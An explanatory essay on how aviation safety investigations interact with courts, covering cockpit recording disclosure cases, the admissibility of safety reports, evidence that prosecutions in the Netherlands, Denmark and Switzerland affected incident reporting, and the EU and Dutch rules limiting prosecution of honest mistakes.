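In March 2015 an Air Canada flight from Toronto hit the ground while trying to land at Halifax in a snowstorm. Of the 138 people on board, 25 went to hospital, according to the Supreme Court of Canada's *Case in Brief* (2022). Passengers sued the airline, its pilots, the manufacturer Airbus, the airport and others for negligence. Airbus asked for the cockpit voice recording and a transcript. The Transportation Safety Board, which had the only copy, refused, and the airline and its pilots supported the refusal.

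A judge in Nova Scotia listened to the cockpit voice recording in private and ordered its release to the parties under strict confidentiality conditions. In *Canada (Transportation Safety Board) v. Carroll‑Byrne* (2022), the Supreme Court of Canada upheld the order by seven votes to two. Justice Kasirer wrote for the majority that relevance and reliability alone do not justify releasing a recording. The party asking for it must also show that the evidence is necessary because it is not available elsewhere. A court should first consider other ways to fill the gap, such as letting the pilots refresh their memories from the safety report.

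Airbus met that test. The pilots had already answered questions under the court's procedure, but their answers left gaps about what happened just before landing. The missing details were central to deciding what caused the accident and who was liable. Airbus could show that the recording probably contained them because the board's report referred to it many times.

The two dissenting judges agreed with much of this test but thought the Nova Scotia judge had not applied it. They thought he had ordered release because the recording would be helpful and would complete the evidence, and that he had wrongly given weight to the role of class actions in changing companies' behaviour. They would have sent the case to a different judge. They also thought the board should have been able to explain its objections without the other parties present. The majority held that the board had no right to do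 so, though a judge who needs help with a recording may allow it.

The Canadian and English courts approached the chilling effect differently. According to *SCC hears case on production of on-board CVR following TSB investigation*, an article by the law firm Alexander Holburn, the Nova Scotia judge found that releasing the cockpit recording would not make pilots talk less freely, because they are professionals and other jurisdictions release such recordings. The key passages also came from a stage of flight when crews should discuss only operational matters, so there was little private conversation to expose.

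In the 2022 Shoreham case, by contrast, the High Court accepted evidence from Julian Firth, a principal inspector at the AAIB. Firth knew of cases in which the use of cockpit recordings for other purposes had influenced crews who could alter a recording. Several experts whose role had been revealed by an inquest had also told him they would not help the AAIB again. This evidence is more than speculation, but it came from the organisation opposing release, and the open judgment does not give the number of cases.

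Courts have better reason to fear a chilling effect when they release witness interviews than when they release cockpit recordings. Pilots have to talk to each other to fly an aircraft, even if a court may hear them later, but a witness can choose to tell an investigator nothing. The Halifax order concerned a civil claim, and Kasirer noted that criminal or disciplinary proceedings may involve different interests.

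### Whether a court may rely on the published report

ICAO objects to courts using the final report's analysis, conclusions or recommendations to decide who was at fault. Investigators sometimes rely on hypotheses, and what they call a causal factor may not be a cause in law. Appendix 3 to the annex recommends that states consider limiting this use by setting up a separate investigation for questions of blame, letting courts use only the factual parts of the report, or keeping the whole report out of such proceedings.

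In the United States, Section 1154(b) of Title 49 of the U.S. Code bars any part of an NTSB accident report from evidence in a lawsuit for damages over a matter the report mentions. The NTSB's regulations apply this bar to the board's own report, which contains its finding of probable cause, but not to its investigators' factual reports. A plaintiff suing an airline can therefore show a jury what investigators measured, but needs their own expert to explain what the measurements mean. Section 1154(b) does not mention criminal trials, so it does not by itself keep an NTSB report out of one.

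England does nearly the reverse. The Court of Appeal held in a civil case, *Rogers v Hoyle*, that AAIB reports are admissible, in a passage the High Court quoted in 2022. Lord Justice Clarke stressed that the AAIB is independent and far better placed than anyone else to obtain and analyse the data. A witness in that case said that most potential claims over air accidents settle on the basis of AAIB reports. But the AAIB's Shoreham report would not have been admissible in a criminal trial, so the police had to investigate the crash themselves.

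Other criminal courts have used safety reports directly, as in the case from Darby's review in which the court accepted the report's finding of probable cause. This is risky for a defendant, because a safety finding needs less proof than a conviction. The defendant may also be unable to challenge the finding properly, because the witness statements behind it are still protected. A court that relies on a safety report's conclusions should at least hear the investigators explain them and let the defence bring its own expert. It is safer to keep the conclusions out of criminal trials altogether, as England does, provided the police have the money and skill to repeat the investigation.

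### What secrecy costs victims and defendants

Protecting these records can keep relevant evidence from the people most affected. In the Shoreham case, bereaved families had waited more than six years for the inquests, and the parents of one victim thought the coroner should see a film that a jury had already seen. Hill complained that the AAIB was using the rules to prevent any scrutiny of its work and that he could not appeal against its findings.

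The usual reply is that the rules protect particular records but leave the underlying facts open to other investigators. Sussex police, for example, had taken about 330 statements of their own by the 2016 hearing. This reply works best for interviews. If a mechanic tells safety investigators about the bolts and then refuses to talk to the police, prosecutors are no worse off than if the safety interview had never happened.

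A separate police investigation does not work when the evidence cannot be collected again. Police cannot repeat the approach to Halifax to find out what the pilots said. Hill did not remember the Shoreham crash, so interviewing him could not replace the film. During Hill's trial, Edis also ruled on test results for a piece of equipment from the aircraft. He said that police should generally investigate for themselves instead of asking what the AAIB had found, but that they could not do so here. A jury was already considering eleven counts of homicide, and he ordered the results to be released. Destructive tests raise the same problem unless police attended them or kept part of the material.

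The reply also assumes that the person asking has the powers of the police, but a defendant cannot search an airline's offices or make its engineers answer questions. Suppose a colleague of the accused mechanic told safety investigators, before dying, that a manager had ordered the mechanic to skip the bolt check. Prosecutors may never look for that evidence, and the defence may not know it exists. A court that kept the statement secret could convict the wrong person to protect a witness who can no longer be prosecuted. The balance should favour release here, but it can only do so if the safety authority is required to tell the judge about the statement.

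Families are in a weaker position, since they depend on a coroner or a civil court to obtain evidence. Under the Norfolk ruling, an English coroner can reopen a safety investigation's findings only if there is credible evidence that the investigation was defective. The 2022 judges applied the same condition to requests for protected records, even though those records may be the best evidence of a defect. The condition did little harm at Shoreham, because the AAIB had described in its reports what the film showed, and a separate review by Britain's aviation regulator agreed with its conclusions on impairment. After a poor investigation, the condition could keep the mistakes hidden. A judge could reduce that danger by examining the disputed record in private before deciding whether the coroner's doubts are credible, much as the Nova Scotia judge listened to the Halifax recording before ordering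 its release.

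## What happened to reporting after prosecutions

Judges who decide whether to release safety records have to predict how pilots and controllers will react, usually without figures, though a few countries have some. In the Netherlands, air traffic controllers filed about half as many incident reports after prosecutors charged three of their colleagues over an aborted take-off. In Denmark, reports rose sharply after a 2001 law protected the people who filed them. Swiss courts convicted controllers over near misses in 2018 and 2019, but nobody seems to have published counts of controllers' reports before and after.

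### The Schiphol prosecution

On 10 December 1998, a Delta Air Lines Boeing 767 was speeding up for take-off in poor visibility at Amsterdam's Schiphol airport when its pilots saw a truck towing a Boeing 747 across the runway. They stopped in time. SKYbrary's *B763, Delta Air Lines, Amsterdam Schiphol Netherlands, 1998* (2022), an entry in an online aviation safety reference, describes the problems in the control tower. An assistant controller without a ground radar screen had to work out the tow's position from unclear radio messages and pass it to a trainee controller. The trainee, who had a screen, saw the tow at the edge of the runway and assumed it had finished crossing. The buttons on a new panel for the stop bars, the lights that hold traffic short of a runway, were ambiguous. The trainee's coach was also working as the tower's supervisor.

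LVNL, the Dutch air traffic control organisation, published its own investigation on 4 March 1999, less than three months later. All 23 recommendations concerned the system the controllers worked in, including its design, staffing and handovers. The Dutch Transport Safety Board, which investigated separately, published similar conclusions in January 2001. About two years after the incident, the prosecutor charged the trainee, the coach and the assistant with providing air traffic control in a way that was, or could be, dangerous.

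In August 2001 a judge acquitted the assistant and sentenced the other two to a fine of about $450 or 20 days in jail. Those two appealed, and the prosecutor appealed against the acquittal. In September 2002 a three-judge court found all three guilty but imposed no punishment. It treated the case as an infringement, a type of offence in which Dutch law presumes blame, so the prosecutor did not have to prove it. The judges acknowledged that the tower's facilities had been "less than optimal" and that the prosecution had deeply affected the controllers' lives. They also took into account that the prosecutor saw the case as something of a test case.

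The journalist Moxon reported that Eurocontrol, the agency that coordinates air traffic across Europe, said the prosecution had cut the number of incident reports from controllers by 50 per cent. Eric Kroese, then the head of LVNL, said, "We are still suffering because of it."

### When the Dutch reports fell and recovered

It is unclear whether reporting fell after the charges or after the convictions. In spring 2004, Flight International cited LVNL as saying that controllers' reports had halved after the prosecution in 2000. SKYbrary describes a 50 per cent fall over the years of the legal proceedings. LVNL (2024), describing its safety practices for Eurocontrol, wrote that reports "tumbled" after the convictions in 2002.

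Annual counts would show when reporting fell, but LVNL does not seem to have published any. The decline probably began before the final verdict, since the 2004 account is much closer to the events than the 2024 account, which mentions the fall only in passing. But LVNL had about a year and a half between the verdict and spring 2004 to notice that reports had halved, so going by the dates alone, the 2024 account could still be right. Reports may also have fallen in stages, first after the charges and again after each judgment.

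It is even harder to say when reporting recovered. *Evaluatie Luchtverkeersleiding Nederland* (Ministerie van Verkeer en Waterstaat, 2005), the transport ministry's review of LVNL, recorded that LVNL was holding back from a joint commission on air traffic incidents because it thought safety data had too little protection. That dispute was between organisations and does not show how often individual controllers were reporting.

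A Dutch law that took effect in January 2007 made it compulsory to report incidents and limited what the state could do to people who reported honest mistakes. *Implementatie van de EU richtlijn (2003/42/EG)* (Zethof, 2008) reviewed the law's first year for the Dutch transport inspectorate. Airlines, air traffic control and the associations of pilots and aircraft technicians had seen no fall in reports to their internal systems since the law took effect, and one of them had seen a clear increase. The inspectorate registered 7,881 incidents in 2007, which matched its forecast, but it had no earlier years to compare them with. Only 314 of the 6,492 incidents it analysed involved air navigation services, so the total is weak evidence about reporting by controllers.

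By 2024 LVNL described its reporting culture as "excellent" and credited the trust it had built with prosecutors over 15 years. The Netherlands Public Prosecution Service's *Report on the Aviation Symposium* (2024) quotes LVNL's safety manager, Job Brüggen, as saying that staff had gradually found the courage to be open about errors. Reporting therefore seems to have recovered at some point between 2004 and 2024, but nobody has published a figure showing when, or whether, it returned to its level before the prosecution.

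### Denmark: a fall without a prosecution, then a rise

Reports had also halved in Denmark, for a different reason. Christensen (2007), a director at the Danish aviation regulator, explained in the presentation *Learning from Incidents* that freedom of information law forced the regulator to reveal the contents of incident reports in 1997. Airlines and other operators complained, and the country's accident investigators stopped giving the regulator supplementary information. By 1998 the number of reports had fallen to half its 1996 level. Christensen did not mention any prosecution.

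The regulator began talks with the transport ministry that year, and in 2001 parliament unanimously changed the law. Reporting became compulsory, and officials could no longer release the reports. SKYbrary's *Flight Safety Reporting in Denmark* notes that, unusually, the law made any breach of that confidentiality a punishable offence. People who reported an event within 72 hours were also immune from prosecution and discipline over it, unless it was an accident or involved sabotage or negligence caused by alcohol or drugs.

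Two sets of figures show what happened next. The regulator's figures appear in Christensen and Denmark's *Implementation of a Mandatory, Confidential and Non-Punitive Reporting System for Civil Aviation* (2003), a paper for an ICAO conference. The others come from Peter Majgård Nørbjerg, who headed incident investigation at Naviair, the Danish air traffic control provider. The psychologist Hudson passed them on in *Drawing the Line*, a report for the Dutch parliament.

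| What people reported | Before the law | After the law | Who gives the figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Operational incidents, reported mainly by pilots** | No count given | Up by more than 75 per cent | Denmark |
| **Aircraft closer together than the rules allow** | About 15 a year | 40 to 50 a year, two years later | Nørbjerg, in Hudson |
| **All air traffic control incidents** | Only the cases in the row above | 980 in the first year | Nørbjerg, in Hudson |
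| **All categories together** | No comparable total | 3,617 in 2002; about 3,700 a year on average up to March 2007 | Denmark; Christensen |

The most striking jump, from 15 to 980, mostly reflects a change in what controllers had to report. Before the law, they reported only cases in which aircraft came too close together. Afterwards, they had to report many other kinds of event too.

The 75 per cent rise compares more similar reports, though the regulator did not say which year it started from. If it started from the low level of the late 1990s, part of the rise was only a recovery. For example, if pilots had filed 100 reports in 1996 and 50 in 1998, a 75 per cent rise from the 1998 figure would give 87.5, still below the 1996 level. The actual rise was somewhat larger, so reporting may have returned to its level before the forced disclosure, or slightly exceeded it.

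The best evidence that controllers reported more is the number of reports of aircraft coming too close together, because the category existed before and after the law and the number roughly tripled. Danish controllers are very unlikely to have become three times as careless in two years. If 50 such events happened every year, controllers had been reporting at most 30 per cent of them (15 ÷ 50) before the law. But the law introduced at the same time immunity, confidentiality and the threat of punishment for not reporting, so nobody can tell how much of the rise came from each.

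The increase lasted. Reports averaged about 3,700 a year over more than five years, slightly more than the 2002 total, so people did not lose interest after the publicity that came with the new law.

### Switzerland and Italy: convictions without counts

Switzerland should have been a good place to look for a chilling effect, because its courts dealt with several controllers within about a year and the cases attracted a lot of attention.

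One Swiss case concerned a near miss on 12 April 2013. A Ryanair pilot who expected turbulence asked to climb but did not give the aircraft's call sign. According to 1815.ch's *Abstände zwischen Flugzeugen nicht eingehalten*, the controller did not check who was calling and cleared a different Ryanair aircraft. In May 2018 the Federal Criminal Court convicted the controller of negligently disrupting public transport and imposed a suspended penalty of 60 daily rates of 300 francs (18,000 francs). The court counted the near miss as a concrete danger to life and limb, according to the Bundesstrafgericht's *TPF 2019 8* (2019), an extract from the judgment. On 27 June 2019 the Federal Supreme Court upheld the conviction, the first time it had done so for a Swiss controller. The law firm Vischer, in *Conviction of air traffic controller* (2019), doubted that the ruling would help the safety culture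 in aviation.

The second case concerned an incident in March 2011, when a controller at Zurich cleared two Swiss airliners to take off on crossing runways. One crew broke off its take-off, and there was no damage or injury. According to Grams luftfartsblogg's *Sveits* (2019), which reposted an American commentary on the cases, the controller reported the incident promptly and faced no disciplinary action. Gurt (2022), in a presentation for Skyguide, which runs Swiss air traffic control, lists a first hearing in 2014, an acquittal in 2016, a conviction by the Zurich high court in 2018 after prosecutors appealed, and a final acquittal by the Federal Supreme Court in 2019. In March 2019 another court convicted a third controller over an incident at Zurich in August 2012, and that case was still under appeal two months later.

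After the 2018 Zurich judgment, Skyguide warned that Switzerland's particularly high reporting rates "may well decline", in a statement republished as Airscope's *Conviction of air traffic controller endangers safety culture*. In an interview with the trade association CANSO (2019), it called treating honest mistakes as crimes "a nightmare for Just Culture". Skyguide employed the accused controllers, and it does not seem to have published any counts since then that would show whether reporting declined.

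The nearest available figures cover Swiss aviation as a whole. SUST, the Swiss transport safety investigation board, received a record 1,566 notifications of aviation incidents in 2019, ten more than in 2018 and about 24 per cent more than the average for 2015 to 2017. That makes a large, general fall in reporting unlikely. But the total includes notifications from pilots and others who had not been prosecuted, so it could hide a fall among controllers. The increase had also almost stopped by 2019, the first full year after the convictions, although a single year is too little to show that the courts contributed.

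The penalties were far heavier in Italy after two aircraft collided on a runway at Milan's Linate airport in October 2001, killing 118 people. In 2004 a court gave a controller and three administrators long prison sentences. Flight International said the severity "smacked of scapegoating" and taught people in aviation to avoid attention instead of improving. It predicted that the sentences would reduce reporting but gave no Italian figures, and it was writing within a few weeks of the judgment, too early for much effect to be visible.

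### What a fall in reports can mean

The number of reports depends on how many incidents happen and what share of them people report, so a drop in the total doesn't by itself show which has changed. Suppose controllers have 200 incidents a year and report 60 per cent of them, or 120. If they become afraid and report only 30 per cent, the total drops to 60. It would also drop to 60 if they still reported 60 per cent but the number of incidents halved to 100. The drop in reporting makes flying more dangerous, because investigators hear about only 60 of the 200 incidents instead of 120, whereas the drop in incidents is an improvement.

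A change in definition can produce the same numbers. If half of the 120 reports were about bird strikes and the organisation moved these to a separate system, the count would also fall to 60.

Report totals can be hard to interpret, as with Danish figures on runway incursions, in which an aircraft, vehicle or person is on a runway without permission. Christensen reported 23 incursions in private flying in 2002, 52 in 2003, 31 in 2004, 18 in 2005 and 9 in 2006. The regulator had started a campaign against incursions in autumn 2002, and the doubling in 2003 may mean only that the campaign taught pilots to recognise and report them. Christensen saw the later fall as a gradual improvement. That is plausible, but the numbers would also have fallen if pilots had grown tired of filling in forms.

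Organisations can separate the two explanations by counting some incidents automatically. If radar records show that aircraft came too close together as often as before while controllers' reports halve, then controllers are reporting a smaller share of incidents. Comparing reports of minor and serious incidents also helps. Fear should reduce reports of minor mistakes that nobody else saw much more than reports of an aborted take-off in front of two flight crews. None of the published accounts of the fall in Dutch reports includes either comparison.

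For Schiphol, the other explanations can still be roughly tested. Air traffic weakened after September 2001 but did not halve, and the airport still handled 418,600 flights in 2004. LVNL's improvements to the tower after the 1998 incident may have made some mistakes rarer, but it would be remarkable if they had halved incidents of every kind. The rules on measuring safety did change, because a law that took effect in stages in 1999 and 2000 introduced a new quality and safety system at LVNL. Such a system would normally produce more reports, though LVNL may also have started counting them differently.

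By far the most likely explanation for most of the Dutch decline is that controllers reported fewer of their mistakes, not that the charges made them more careful. It is much easier for a frightened controller to leave a form blank than to make half as many mistakes. Fear can also do little to prevent slips such as misreading a screen, because people do not choose to make them. Hudson argued that there was no evidence that the threat of prosecution makes aviation professionals more careful, as they already fear failing to meet their own standards. However, Hudson was recommending legal immunity for people who report, and a lack of evidence does not prove that deterrence never works.

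### How much the evidence can support

Eurocontrol, Flight International and SKYbrary all give the 50 per cent figure, but they probably all took it, directly or indirectly, from LVNL, the only organisation that held the reports. The figure is therefore less well supported than its repetition suggests. None of the three gives the number of reports, the years compared or the kinds of report counted.

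LVNL also had a reason to emphasise the fall in reporting. It employed the three controllers, and it wrote in 2024 that the case made it possible to demonstrate the harm done by prosecutions "numerically" to the Dutch government, the European Commission and Eurocontrol, which was campaigning for laws to protect controllers. But LVNL was also admitting that its own safety system was working badly, which a safety organisation would not do lightly. Reporting probably did fall a lot, but the exact size of the fall is less certain.

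The Danish figures come from officials who were presenting their own reform to other countries and from Nørbjerg, a manager at the company whose staff it protected. Both sources do at least give numbers of reports, and the numbers roughly agree. The regulator said that about 24 per cent of its 3,617 reports in 2002, or about 870, concerned air traffic control. Nørbjerg counted 980 in the system's first year, a period that probably differs from 2002 by some months.

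Researchers could learn more by comparing an organisation affected by a prosecution with a similar one that was not. If reports fell by 50 per cent in the Netherlands and by 5 per cent at a comparable service in a neighbouring country over the same years, the prosecution would probably have caused most of the difference. Nobody seems to have done such a study. The closest thing is a remark by Erik Merckx, then head of safety enhancement at Eurocontrol, who told Flight International in 2004 that there had been no similar fall across Europe. That is consistent with a Dutch cause, but Eurocontrol's central reporting system was still new and not yet trusted, so it might have missed falls elsewhere.

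Health care has the same problem, and hospitals keep far more records of mistakes than control towers do. Patient Safety and Quality Healthcare's *From Punitive Action to Confidential Reporting* (2007) follows how learning from incidents changed over time after a move away from punishment. Such a study can show whether reporting changed after the reform, but without a similar group that kept the old rules, it cannot rule out other causes, such as new managers or a simpler reporting form. It also deals with punishment for reported incidents in general, and criminal charges are a rarer and more frightening kind.

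Fear of punishment is only one reason people keep quiet. Hudson also lists embarrassment, conflict with colleagues and the belief that nothing will change. A 1990 study he cites found that near-miss reports at a petrochemical company dealt more with equipment and design, and less with organisational problems, than investigations of actual accidents did. The researchers thought workers reported what they expected someone to fix. Legal protection would not have made those workers report more organisational problems.

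In *Meldingen en bescherming bij incidenten in de burgerluchtvaart*, her advice to the Dutch parliament on the law that took effect in 2007, Sorgdrager wrote that concern about prosecution "leads or can lead" to less willingness to report. She thought experience would have to show whether the new rules caused a problem.

It is therefore reasonable to believe that prosecuting people for honest mistakes can reduce reporting, possibly by a large amount. The direct evidence is essentially one case, which LVNL itself called one of the only reported cases of its kind among air traffic control organisations. That is not enough to justify telling a court that a prosecution will halve reporting. The evidence that people respond to legal protection is somewhat better, because it includes the Danish count of aircraft that came too close together.

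### Investigation, charge or conviction

LVNL's report on its own safety investigation of the Schiphol incident came out in March 1999, and no account mentions a fall in reporting between then and the charges at the end of 2000. The incident and LVNL's investigation therefore don't seem to have discouraged other controllers from reporting. The Transport Safety Board's report came out at about the same time as the charges, so their effects on reporting can't be separated by date. No account says when the police began their own inquiry or whether reporting changed then, so the inquiry's separate effect is unknown.

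The punishment itself cannot have done much to reduce reporting. The first judge gave two of the controllers a small fine, the appeal court imposed no punishment, and Kroese was still complaining about the loss of reports afterwards. Controllers could see that colleagues had spent almost two years as defendants over a mistake that the tower's layout had made more likely. They also had reason to think that more cases might follow, since the prosecutor was partly testing the law.

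In Denmark, reports halved because the public could read them, and Christensen mentions no charges. Publicity does not always reduce reporting. *Safety Communication* says that LVNL has published its most serious incidents on its website since 2014 and that its controllers accept this. It also says that prosecutors use the list to check that LVNL follows up on incidents. LVNL now also tells the prosecutor directly about serious events. If LVNL's description of its reporting culture is right, controllers can tolerate a prosecutor knowing about an incident as long as they do not expect to be charged for an honest mistake.

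The people involved in an accident may react sooner than their colleagues elsewhere. Witnesses to the Bellingham pipeline explosion refused interviews once a criminal investigation had begun, because they could become suspects. A controller who was off duty during the Schiphol incident had nothing to fear from that inquiry, and would have had a reason to change reporting habits only once prosecutors showed they were willing to charge people for ordinary errors.

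A later acquittal or a lenient sentence may come too late to restore confidence. The Swiss controller in the 2011 case reported the incident promptly and waited until 2019 for the courts to decide that it was not a crime. Meanwhile, colleagues had to decide whether to report their own mistakes without knowing how the courts would rule. If people fear the charge itself, a country that wants to protect reporting has to restrict which errors prosecutors may charge.

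## Which errors should be prosecuted

If prosecutors do not open cases over honest mistakes, safety investigators do not have to compete with them for the evidence. European law protects people who report aviation incidents from most proceedings over what they report. The Netherlands, where air traffic controllers' reports roughly halved after the Schiphol prosecution, has gone further by limiting what its prosecutors see and charge. In both cases, the protection does not cover intentional wrongdoing or gross negligence. Most people in aviation and in prosecutors' offices accept that limit, but they disagree about who should decide whether someone has crossed it and how much evidence the decision requires.

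### What Article 16 protects

*Regulation (EU) No 376/2014* (2014) requires pilots, mechanics, controllers, ground handlers and some other aviation staff to report events that may seriously threaten safety, normally within 72 hours. Anyone may report other hazards voluntarily. Article 16 protects both the person who files a report and the people mentioned in it.

If a mechanic reports having left a bolt loose, the employer may not penalise the mechanic because of the report. An authority may not use the report against the mechanic, or a colleague mentioned in it, in disciplinary or administrative proceedings. The state also may not bring proceedings over an inadvertent breach of the law that it knows about only from a report. This last protection would not apply if an inspector had already found the loose bolt.

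The duty to refrain is "without prejudice to applicable national criminal law", so a country that treats ordinary negligence as a crime can still prosecute the mechanic. States may extend the protection to criminal cases but don't have to. Victims can still sue if national law lets them. Britain kept the article after leaving the Union, but its version, *Article 16 Protection of the information source*, places the duty on the aviation regulator rather than the state as a whole.

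Two kinds of conduct lose the protection. One is wilful misconduct, which the regulation does not define. The other, which lawyers usually call gross negligence, requires a "manifest, severe and serious disregard of an obvious risk" and a profound failure to take the care that the situation evidently required of a professional. The conduct must also have caused foreseeable damage or seriously compromised safety.

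A loose bolt may well compromise safety, so the case against a mechanic would depend on the other parts of the test. A mechanic who forgot to tighten the bolt did not disregard a risk, because the mechanic never noticed one, but a mechanic who saw the loose bolt and released the aircraft anyway because the shift was ending probably did.

According to the regulation's preamble, someone who was required to report an event and intentionally did not should also lose their protection, even if a colleague's report mentions them.

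### The Dutch instruction

The regulation did not oblige Dutch prosecutors to change how they apply criminal law, but they did so through instruction 2020A001, which the Dutch Public Prosecution Service (2020) brought into force on 1 March 2020. It replaced a 2006 instruction that had protected only people who made compulsory reports, and did not protect them if the event was an accident or a serious incident.

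The mechanic's report, or the employer's data from it, goes to the Aviation Occurrence Analysis Bureau (ABL), part of the Dutch transport inspectorate. Prosecutors cannot search the ABL's files. Dutch officials must normally tell a prosecutor what they know about an offence if asked, but the instruction exempts them here. The ABL forwards a report only if it suspects intent or gross negligence. The ABL and the national aviation prosecutor meet regularly to discuss how to apply that test, and industry representatives join them to discuss borderline cases.

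A forwarded report counts only as the ABL's opinion. The prosecutor decides whether to investigate and can use the report as a guide but not as evidence against the person who filed it. The service bases that restriction on the *Saunders* judgment about compelled answers. In effect, the mechanic has use immunity but not derivative-use immunity, so police who read about the bolt can photograph it. They can also use the report itself against the mechanic's employer.

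Prosecutors need more than a suspicion to bring charges. In principle, they prosecute only accidents, serious incidents, serious endangerment and systematic violations, and only when intent or gross negligence caused them. The instruction takes its definition of gross negligence from the regulation and gives no examples, so the meaning has to come from individual cases. The national aviation prosecutor reviews every aviation case and, where necessary, advises the local prosecutor on how to settle it.

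The requirement of intent or gross negligence matters because Dutch law presumes blame for minor offences, as it did for the Schiphol controllers. The College van procureurs-generaal (2006), the board that heads the prosecution service, gave this reason for adding the requirement to the earlier instruction. On the published facts, it would be hard to justify charging the controllers under the present rules.

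Lesser offences can still cost people money if prosecutors learn of them from a source other than a report filed under the regulation. The Netherlands Public Prosecution Service describes a private pilot who flew straight at a glider being winched into the air and swerved away after a collision alert. The people in the glider told the aviation police, and the pilot accepted a €1,000 settlement, a payment that ends a case without a trial. Prosecutors could not have offered a settlement for an inadvertent offence they knew of only from such a report.

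An independent committee reviewed the reporting law after its first years. *Veiligheidsbeleid Burgerluchtvaart* (2009), a letter from the Dutch government to parliament, summarised the committee's findings. The inspectorate had forwarded no reports to prosecutors, and no criminal investigation had started from one. People were very willing to report, but some airline staff still distrusted prosecutors. The government thought this distrust came mostly from criminal investigations of serious incidents, which the 2006 instruction did not cover. The committee thought a lack of useful feedback discouraged reporting more than fear of prosecutors did.

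### Prosecutors who know aviation

How well a rule about gross negligence works depends on the judgement of the prosecutor applying it. Since January 2024 the Dutch prosecution service has had an Aviation Expertise Centre that handles cases from the whole country. It works with aviation police who have flying experience. *Reconciling Criminal Law Enforcement with Just Culture* (van Bijsterveldt and Verhaegh, 2023) says these officers take the same training programme as the Dutch Safety Board's investigators. Katja van Bijsterveldt is the national aviation prosecutor, and Aco Verhaegh is the service's policy adviser on aviation.

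Countries with few aviation cases may not be able to justify a specialist office, but their prosecutors can get help from outside experts. Twice a year, Eurocontrol runs a three-day course with the European Cockpit Association, which represents pilots, and the international federation of air traffic controllers' associations. The course trains aviation professionals to assist prosecutors and judges. One aim is to help prosecutors decide whether a judicial investigation is needed. By 2023, pilots and controllers from 36 countries had attended, according to HindSight (2023), Eurocontrol's safety magazine.

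The Dutch centre also wanted prosecutors to learn from each other, and used the Dutch Public Prosecution Service's *Network of European aviation prosecutors* (2024) to invite colleagues across Europe to join a network. It launched the network in Slovenia on 23 September 2025. The Dutch Public Prosecution Service's *Kick-off meeting of the European Network of Prosecutors on Aviation Cases* (2025) lists prosecutors and judges from eight other countries at the launch, including Belgium, Greece and Poland. Prosecutors from eight more, including Germany, Switzerland and the United Kingdom, had agreed to join. Members plan to meet online regularly to compare how each country applies just culture, but they will still have to apply their own national laws. The announcement does not mention France or Italy, whose prosecutors have brought some of the best-known cases.

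### The case for prosecution

The threat of punishment can do little to stop someone misreading a screen, but it is more likely to deter deliberate acts, such as drinking before a flight or signing for work that nobody did. Van Bijsterveldt and Verhaegh write that alcohol is the main factor in Dutch criminal cases involving airlines. At one foreign airline, co-workers' remarks about excessive drinking had prompted several inspections. Those co-workers evidently did not think that safety required them to keep quiet. Managers are even better placed to respond to a threat, because someone who postpones a repair to save money may have weeks to think about it.

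The possibility of prosecution can also make concealment riskier than openness. Astrid Nienhuis, who prosecuted the Schiphol controllers, still thinks the case was necessary because LVNL was trying to keep the police and prosecutors out. Dutch prosecutors now count it in people's favour if they report an incident openly and try to learn from it, and may treat a refusal to do so as a reason to act.

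Equality before the law is also an argument against exempting aviation. A lorry driver who kills someone through carelessness can face trial, and it is hard to explain to the family of someone killed by a careless pilot why aviation should be different. FlightGlobal reported that speakers at a Royal Aeronautical Society conference in April 2010 called the industry naive for expecting a conditional immunity that no other business has. Harold Caplan, a veteran aviation lawyer, proposed limiting special aviation offences to flying or working without a proper licence or in breach of its conditions, and leaving everything else to ordinary criminal law.

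A criminal case may also be victims' only recourse. The Paris lawyer Simon Foreman told the conference that safety investigators have no mandate to consider victims' rights. In Britain a coroner can investigate on their behalf, but in France only the criminal court can, which helps to explain why French prosecutors bring so many cases that end in acquittal. Caplan replied that airlines and insurers had compensated the Concorde victims' families within a year, so the later trial seemed marginal. But families do not learn from compensation who knew about a danger and ignored it. Even a case that ends without charges can give relatives an explanation, and van Bijsterveldt and Verhaegh stress relatives' interest in a thorough and quick investigation.

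Finally, companies can use the language of safety to protect themselves, by redescribing almost any decision as a "system failure" for which nobody in particular is responsible. The people who decide what counts as an honest mistake are often the suspect's colleagues and employer, who know the work but also have an interest in the answer. The Dutch cabinet weighed similar concerns in 2009 and refused to restrict prosecutors further, because it thought doing so would ignore the importance of a just society.

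### The case against prosecuting error

The best-known statement of the opposing view is a joint resolution of October 2006. The Flight Safety Foundation's *Aviation Safety Groups Issue Joint Resolution Condemning Criminalization of Accident Investigations* (2006) announced it on behalf of the foundation, the Royal Aeronautical Society, the French air and space academy and CANSO, whose members run air traffic control. The four organisations were reacting to a run of cases that included the Concorde charges and the manslaughter case against Skyguide staff over a 2002 mid-air collision. The International Society of Air Safety Investigators signed the resolution in 2010.

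Under the resolution, the main purpose of an investigation is to find the causes of an accident, not to punish individuals. It calls on states to adopt stricter guidelines before opening criminal investigations, and to keep safety reports from being used directly in court. It also criticises prosecutors' reliance on poorly trained experts. But it makes an exception for sabotage and for "willful or particularly egregious reckless conduct". Its supporters conceded in AeroSafety World's *Criminalization* (2007) that prosecution is appropriate in extreme cases. Their stated position is therefore close to that of the Dutch prosecutors.

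The resolution also states that, outside those exceptions, prosecution is not an effective deterrent. That is plausible for slips, but the evidence is thin. The Dutch review committee found that prosecutors' actions had generally produced no demonstrable improvement in civil aviation safety, but this does not show that they had no effect.

A better argument is that courts are bad at telling gross negligence from bad luck. *The criminalization of human error in aviation and healthcare* (Dekker, 2010) cites research on hindsight bias, the tendency to think an outcome was easier to foresee once one knows it happened. A judge who knows that an aircraft crashed may therefore think the risk was more obvious than it looked to the mechanic. Dekker also describes a Swedish nurse who was convicted of a medication error, although others had reported more than 300 errors of that kind to the regulator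 that year. This weakens the argument from equality, because prosecuting one professional in hundreds for the same kind of mistake does not treat them equally.

Prosecution can also make people and companies hide evidence or protect themselves. Dekker reports that pilots in New Zealand began disabling cockpit voice recorders after prosecutors won access to the recording from a fatal 1995 crash. The barrister Charles Haddon-Cave told the 2010 conference that companies increasingly wrote procedures as "a bulwark against criticism" rather than to improve how they worked.

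Francis Schubert, then Skyguide's chief operating officer, accepted much of this but blamed the industry for arguing its case badly. Schubert said the industry had drawn up its message alone and assumed that safety overrides justice. Annex 13 had provided only for the protection of investigators' data, but campaigners for just culture were now challenging the right to prosecute at all, a position Schubert called untenable.

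Schubert proposed that courts should normally deal only with events that meet ICAO's definition of an accident. They should investigate a lesser incident only if it created a concrete danger, not a hypothetical one. There must also be "clear evidence of gross negligence or deliberate criminal intention".

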